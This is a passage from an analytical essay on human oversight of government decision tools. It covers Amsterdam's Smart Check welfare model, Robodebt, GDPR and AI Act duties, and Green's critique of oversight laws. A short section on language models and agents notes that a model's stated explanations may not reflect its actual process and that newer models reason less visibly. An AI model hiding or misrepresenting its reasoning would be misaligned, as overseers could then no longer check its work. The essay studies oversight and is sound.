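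Opacity also makes some faults harder to remove. Deleting nationality from a list of inputs is easy, but a learned model may still pick up much the same information from a postcode or a combination of harmless-looking facts. Because the list doesn't show this, someone has to compare how often the model wrongly selects people of different nationalities, which requires knowing their nationality and which selections were wrong.

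The premise about visibility is partly right. Being able to read a tool mainly affects how quickly people can prove a fault and what evidence they need. People can often discover that a tool is failing without being able to read it, and being able to read it is not enough to correct it.

### Amsterdam's careful experiment

Amsterdam set out in 2019 to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select which applications for social assistance to investigate, a choice caseworkers had made until then. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

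The designers used an "explainable boosting machine", a learned model that lets people see how much each fact adds to a score. It used 15 facts, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

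The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, although it had no information about anyone's nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Even this finding depended on how the city counted. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists, gives the figures for Dutch citizens and others:

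| First version of the model | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the measure in the second row and unfair to the Dutch by the measure in the third. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a reasonable choice, but a different city could have chosen the third and concluded that the model treated foreigners too leniently. If the true rate of errors differs between two groups, equalizing one measure generally makes others less equal.

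The designers then gave some training cases more weight and others less, until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. This widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that should have been flagged. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November.

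According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably arose because the designers had set the cut-off too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though everyone could read the model.

Some of the difference may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 88 of the 800 women and 72 of the 800 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a gap at least this large would appear almost one time in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. The actual numbers may have been better or worse. A pilot of a few months may be too small to show whether a model is fair to each of several groups.

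### Did control work in Amsterdam?

On an optimistic reading, the city was in control. It decided in advance what the model had to achieve, measured whether it did, and stopped when it didn't. A person checked every flagged application before any investigation. The failure cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, and no one has reported that it drove a family into poverty. By contrast, Robodebt's managers never properly evaluated their pilot before expanding the system nationwide.

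On a pessimistic reading, the usual safeguards failed and the city was lucky to have a trial. Its data protection officer, an outside data commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed it since March 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment threatened people's rights. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors only in the month it had planned to begin.

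The city also went back to a flawed process. While developing the model, it had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias, then postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, told the Pulitzer Center that stopping was "a bit like no decision".

Both readings are fair, because the city controlled Smart Check but had much less control over how it selected people for investigation. It now knows this mainly because of its failed model, since nobody had counted the caseworkers' mistakes before the project.

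### Simpler models and published formulas

The designers of Smart Check learned more from counting outcomes than from reading the model. Reading a model is still useful, especially to managers who have to decide what it should be allowed to consider. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, which draws on the same interviews as Veale and colleagues' later paper, a police contractor describes building each model with and without the sensitive variables. The client, who should be the one making this policy choice, could then see how much accuracy the variables added and decide whether the gain justified using them.

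A tax analyst valued readable models partly because officials sometimes have to explain a decision to a taxpayer or defend it before a tribunal. Robodebt's tribunal defeats show why that matters, but they also show that an institution can continue a scheme after losing 29 times.

Publishing a model is not necessarily dangerous. The British and Dutch prison services have published the weights in their formulas for predicting reoffending. Other interviewees feared that offenders or tax evaders would exploit such information, but their concerns were mostly hypothetical.

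A readable formula also doesn't show where its data came from. One tax agency worried that auditors with a financial interest in their results might let a fraud grow before acting on it. The model would then be trained on their findings, and an analyst could understand every weight in it without knowing that the auditors had delayed.

### Registers

A public register makes it easier to learn that a tool exists, but it is less clear that a register helps anyone learn that the tool has failed. Smart Check is a discouraging example. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use. But two years after the pilot, the entry still listed as advantages that the model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do and judges applications better than staff. The entry gives no results from the pilot.

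The public body that runs a tool writes the tool's entry in the register, usually when it is most hopeful about the tool. A councillor from another city who read the entry for Smart Check might well decide to copy it. The register would be far more useful if each entry had to include the tool's error rates in use and, if it was stopped, the reason.

Journalists obtained Amsterdam's results through a public records request they had made before the city registered the model. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned that government bodies were still widely using ill-considered algorithms and that "very little has changed" since the childcare inquiry.

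### Audits

Outside audits have a better record, provided the auditor can get the evidence. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. According to the Pulitzer Center, journalists who obtained Rotterdam's code, model and training data were able to show that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Their team was fairly small, and the city could have done the same analysis itself at any time.

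Access is usually the difficulty, and in other investigations Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material. Amsterdam co-operated, but privacy law prevented it from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. When the city repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results, a sign that it had kept a weak record of what it tested.

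An auditor who depends on the institution's account can also make matters worse. The Australian Ombudsman's favourable conclusion in 2017 helped Robodebt continue for another two and a half years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and officials a legal duty to assist. It also recommended that the government open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts and consider creating a body to audit those decisions.

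These changes would probably have helped in 2015, when few people outside the two departments knew about the averaging. They would have helped less after December 2016, because newspapers were already reporting it and the government needed a reason to act.

Timing also limits what institutions can see. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's tool passed its bias test before the pilot but failed during it, so an audit that ended when the tool went live would have missed the failure.

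### Explanations

Explanations did not change how much Dutch police officers trusted a tool's advice, but they may do more good when given to the people a decision affects. Those people often know something the institution does not. A café worker, for example, knows when she worked, and in Michigan most people who managed to appeal had a good case. A notice that sets out the calculation, names the records behind it and says how to object lets each of them check the result and challenge errors.

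Explanations help claimants challenge errors most when the tool follows rules. A claimant who is told "We divided your annual pay by 26" can dispute that calculation. A notice that lists the three characteristics that contributed most to a risk score is much harder to dispute, because all three may be accurate even when the score is wrong.

An institution also has to collect the objections and count them. The royal commission recommended that Australia's benefits agency tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions and set up better ways for front-line staff to report problems. Both are cheap compared with a new audit body. With either in place, Robodebt's managers might have seen the same mistake in file after file within months.

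### Language models in government offices

Language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions, make some of this oversight harder. Vinge and Fjaestad observe that rule-based tools can reproduce the predictability people expect of a bureaucracy, but language models hardly can. When asked to explain an answer, a model produces a fluent paragraph, but this is another output and may not describe how the model reached the answer.

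The US Department of Veterans Affairs used an AI tool in 2025 to help choose which contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had written instructions for a commercial model to identify contracts the department could do without. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and it valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should run the code and simply follow its output.

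Officials could easily have checked much of this without understanding the model. The instructions were in plain English, the limit on length was in the code, and officials could have compared the values with the department's own purchasing records. But nothing they could read explained why the model classified one contract as essential and another as dispensable. To check those classifications, someone who knew the hospitals would have had to judge a sample of contracts independently and compare the answers with the model's.

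Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, add a long series of intermediate choices. An institution can log what an agent does and may hope to read the reasoning it writes along the way, but this reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

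Agencies will then have to rely more on checking results, as Amsterdam did. They can do this when an agent fills in a tax form, because an official can work out the correct figures. It is much harder when the agent decides which hospital services to cut, because a mistake may not show until a patient needs one of them.

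## Can a legal duty of human oversight restore control?

Legislators who worry about decision tools have mostly chosen to require that a person take part in the decision. Europe's two main laws of this sort are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, which restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the AI Act of 2024, which sets out what the person overseeing the software must be able to do. Both laws are based on the assumption that an official in the right position can catch the tool's mistakes, but many of the officials in the experiments and field studies could not.

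### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. The most important exception for public bodies allows a government to pass a law authorising automated decisions, provided the law includes safeguards.

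The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap. Nissewaard could say its score decided nothing, because an investigator reviewed every file before the municipality acted. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

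The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. A public body that buys a score from a supplier can create the same problem for a benefit claimant.

This test depends on how officials behave. Two welfare offices might buy the same scoring tool. If caseworkers in one nearly always follow the score, while those in the other treat it as one fact among many, the score may be a decision in the first office and only advice in the second. Neither office can be sure how the score will count until its staff have used the tool for some time.

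Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and will next hold talks with the European Parliament. The current text applies until those talks produce a new law.

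The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of this duty. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell the people concerned and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. A stricter rule remains for sensitive data, such as health records. The act treats a decision as automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it, and lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

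The British approach relies more on people to object after a decision has been made. That would have been little help to Deanna Amato, who learned of her Robodebt only after the government had taken her tax refund.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include some tools that control access to essential public services. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

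Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second confirmation for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate, even though mistakes by these authorities can lead to someone being detained.

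None of this binds anyone yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as public benefits to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. She objects that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would be unlikely to welcome a stricter version of Article 14.

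The amendment also no longer requires organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to find and correct bias. It gives risk scores for public permits as an example of where bias can arise. This permission may prove more useful than any warning about automation bias, because an agency needs such data to check its tool for discrimination.

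The act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A European system like Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

The most thorough criticism of such laws is Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of automated tools in government. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and the child-protection tool in Allegheny County.

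He sorted them by what they ask of people:

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Insist that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

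The counts describe his collection but are less representative of laws worldwide. He included the ten American documents because the tools were controversial, and all ten fall into the second group. His argument depends much more on whether people can do what each approach requires than on these counts.

He argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions do little, because in the most disputed uses, such as bail and child protection, a person already makes the final decision. The restrictions may also tempt an agency to add a person who approves everything. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human review afterwards, but many of those harmed won't know about this right or have the means to use it.

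The second approach relies on officials to use their discretion well. Green cites research in which people could not tell good advice from bad, so they rejected accurate recommendations and followed inaccurate ones. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from their tools, typically to jail people the tool would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

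None of the documents in the third group defines "meaningful", but Green finds three conditions in them. Officials must be able to disagree with the tool, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the tool. Judges already meet the first condition, but this has not made their overrides good. For the second, he cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust a tool more even when it was wrong. The third is difficult to meet because automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. A risk score can also lead people to weigh risk more heavily without noticing.

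Some of the guidance on human oversight could make decisions worse. European and British regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if officials agree with the tool too often. Suppose a tool is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and the agency using it tells staff to override 1,000 so that its decisions don't count as solely automated. Even if reviewers caught all 500 mistakes, they would have to reverse 500 correct recommendations to meet the target. The agency would end up with 500 errors, as many as if it had no reviewers. Real reviewers would miss some of the tool's mistakes and leave it with more.

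### How well his first claim has held up

Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, but part of his evidence was weaker than this sounds. Judges who jail more people than a tool recommends are not necessarily wrong, because they may know something about the defendants that the tool doesn't. Many of the other studies were laboratory experiments with laypeople, who may be more easily misled than professionals.

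Later research has filled some of these gaps, partly in his favour. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and still found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Professional experience doesn't always protect people from bad advice either. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, whatever their level of experience.

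But in a randomised trial in Colorado, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when child-protection workers could see a score, and a trial in Pennsylvania also had encouraging results. Green mentioned the Allegheny County study, in which hotline staff overrode many faulty scores, as an exception, but it now looks less like one.

The trials mainly show that people can do better with a tool than without one, whereas the laws are meant to ensure that people catch the tool's mistakes. For example, a child-protection team may make good use of a score as a summary of a family's history and still be unable to tell which scores are wrong.

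Green's claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee a tool. Green himself calls the upper limit of oversight an open question, and he thinks it may help to have officials make a preliminary decision before they see the tool's advice. But his evidence and the later studies support the narrower claim that legislators can't assume oversight will work in an office where nobody has tested it. Bail judges and hotline staff both had the power to override, and the law would have treated them much the same.

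### Oversight as an excuse for weak tools

Green's second claim is that these policies do harm by making faulty tools acceptable. His main example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a COMPAS score. The state's supreme court worried that the tool might be inaccurate or biased, and that relying on it might violate due process. The court still allowed judges to use the scores, as long as they used their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

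Green points out a contradiction in this. There is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence, but a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, and then its accuracy matters. The court used the judge's discretion to avoid deciding whether COMPAS was good enough for a courtroom.

Public bodies can do the same when they defend a tool to the public. Austria's employment service said its algorithm for sorting job seekers was objective and precise. When critics objected, it described the algorithm as just a "second opinion" that staff would review. These positions are hard to reconcile, because staff who correct the algorithm whenever they disagree bring back the subjective judgement it was meant to replace.

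These examples show that courts and agencies cite human oversight when they defend weak tools, but not that anyone would have rejected the tools without it. If the Wisconsin court couldn't have cited oversight, it might have banned COMPAS, or it might have accepted the score with fewer conditions. Amsterdam is a partial counterexample. The city promised that a person would check every application its model flagged, but it still tested the model and abandoned it. Human oversight seems most likely to become an excuse where nobody has set a standard that the tool must meet.

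### Who has to answer

Human oversight is also supposed to give the public someone who can answer for the decision. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in treating accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a court or parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The process has three stages: information about what the actor did, an explanation of why, and possible consequences.

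When a tool advises an official, the forum needs to know how the tool reached its advice and what the official did with it. Each stage can fail if either piece of information is missing.

At the information stage, the agency may have nothing to hand over. Most of the American public bodies that received records requests about their algorithms had no access to the algorithms. Even with full access to the algorithm, a forum would need a record of what the official contributed to the decision, and an official who accepts a score with one click usually leaves none.

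Officials cannot fully explain a decision when they don't know how the tool produced its score. A caseworker can say that she investigated a family because its score was high, but not why it was high. Busuioc therefore recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models, which would help officials supervise the tool and justify decisions to citizens. Even with such a model, a judge may know every factor behind a score and still not know how much the score affected the sentence.

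Consequences can fail even when the other two stages work. Australia's government kept running Robodebt after tribunals had rejected its calculations about 29 times. Consequences may also fall on the wrong person, a problem the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the people responsible for it.

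In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken match from their facial recognition system. According to Green, all three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had put it into use despite opposition from many residents.

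The detective had some control, since he could have looked for other evidence before anyone made an arrest. Green accepts this and argues that officials should be held accountable for their mistakes, but less so if their agency gave them a bad tool and had no evidence that they could oversee it. This seems right, because an official with some control should share the blame with the people who chose the tool.

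The moral crumple zone seems to conflict with the evidence from Kentucky, where judges apparently followed recommendations so that they would be blamed less for mistakes. The Detroit detective followed the machine and was blamed anyway. The difference may be that Kentucky's recommendations came from the state as official policy, while Detroit's police could describe the match as a lead that the detective should have checked. If so, an agency that tells its staff the tool is "only advice" can benefit when they defer to it and still blame them when it is wrong.

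Article 26 of the AI Act could increase or reduce the risk that individual overseers take the blame. It requires agencies to assign oversight to particular people, who can then be blamed if something goes wrong. But it also requires those people to have authority, training and support, so a detective who had none of these could answer that his employer had broken the law first.

### What could make the duty mean something

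The AI Act requires suppliers to make overseers aware of automation bias, and a supplier could try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can't give a busy caseworker fewer files. Her employer can, but has no matching duty to keep her aware of the bias.

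The duty is also hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether staff received a warning, but it can rarely prove that the bias caused a particular decision, especially where nobody agrees on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could, for example, require a supplier to test whether users notice planted errors, and a regulator could check the results. Most of the standards are still unfinished, so there is time to add such requirements.

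The EDPS gives more practical detail, although it says it is not interpreting the law. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job.

Poland's job centres met the first condition and failed most of the others. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Under the rules, advisers could change a person's category, but in practice they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

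The fourth and least familiar condition concerns the overseer's intentions. The EDPS applies it to Robodebt, where staff were under pressure to process debts quickly and so had little reason to protect people from false ones. "Intentions" is a slightly misleading word, since the staff were responding to targets set by their managers. A law can require an override button, but it would have trouble making managers welcome its use.

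The Amsterdam police come closer to meeting the conditions, because the force has in effect given its intelligence specialists the job of questioning the crime map. Managers in Berlin monitored whether officers followed the map, so a legal right to disregard it would have been much less useful there.

Some of the EDPS's suggestions take little effort, such as training staff on examples of the tool's failures. Others take much more, such as the "four-eyes principle", which doubles the work of review by having a second person check each important decision. The second reviewer adds little if both have seen the same score, so it is better for the two to decide independently. Airport security uses another technique, inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. A benefits office would find this harder to copy because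 fictional fraud cases, unlike images of bombs, look much like honest claims from people who have had bad luck.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises agencies to treat a tool as if it operated alone when officials rely heavily on its recommendations. An agency would then have to ask whether it would trust the tool without human oversight.

### Institutional oversight

Green would make that question central to the law. He proposes replacing the general requirement of human oversight with two-stage institutional oversight, which puts the burden on the agency before it uses a tool.

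In the first, the agency writes a report to justify the tool. The report must show that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning a use that no amount of accuracy could make acceptable. Green puts facial recognition by the police in this category. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the tool deserves trust, judged by rigorous tests and by openness about its code and data. Together these suggest who should decide:

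| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is not trustworthy** | Mainly people, using the tool only if research shows that it helps | People alone |
| **Tool is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, using the tool only if research shows that it helps |

Norway's automatic child benefit belongs in the bottom left, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Child protection belongs on the right. Before its staff work with the tool, the agency must show by experiment that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests starting with laypeople online, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the tool. The agency must also plan how to monitor the officials' overrides afterwards.

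In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and cannot use the tool until the public or an elected body approves it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to discuss their plans for surveillance technology at a public meeting and then get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

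In several of the cases above, this would have forced decisions that nobody properly made. Wisconsin would have had to find out how COMPAS used gender. Detroit's police chief would have had to defend a 96% error rate before the first arrest. It also makes the moral crumple zone harder to exploit, because the report names the people who chose the tool.

Gathering this evidence would take a long time and many cases, however. The Colorado trial took 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Nissewaard opened forty files a year with its score, so it would have needed more than a century to reach as many cases. Small public bodies would have to pool their trials or rely on a national tester. Pooling would have been possible in the Netherlands, where at least 25 municipalities were using similar tools in 2021. Online experiments with laypeople are easier to run, but they are a poor guide to how experienced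 officials behave, and no short experiment can show how staff will behave after five years with a tool that is usually right.

The agency also writes its own report. Australia's Cabinet reviewed the Robodebt proposal, but officials had left the central rule out of it. A city council with no technical staff would be as easy to mislead. Inviting public comment doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the comments, as the Federal Communications Commission found when it received 22 million of them. The EDPS summarises further safeguards proposed by Laux, including rotating reviewers so that they don't grow close to the institution, and a right to challenge the oversight in court.

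A council may also approve a tool too early, or its approval may go out of date. Amsterdam's model passed its bias test but then failed in the pilot. A supplier may also retrain an approved model every few months, so without a new vote the council's approval would apply to a version no longer in use. But if every new version needs a vote, the council will soon stop reading the reports. A workable rule might require a new vote only when the agency changes what the tool predicts, how it weighs different mistakes, or what officials do with the result. Regular published tests could cover routine retraining.

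Green's default is also uneven, because if the agency can't prove that a tool helps, people go on deciding and nobody has to prove that they decide well. He notes that an agency can reject a tool and still change how it makes decisions, but his procedure doesn't require the agency to improve them. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to take over their choices. A fairer procedure would require the agency to test its existing decisions the same way, in the same report, before it asks anyone to approve or reject the tool.
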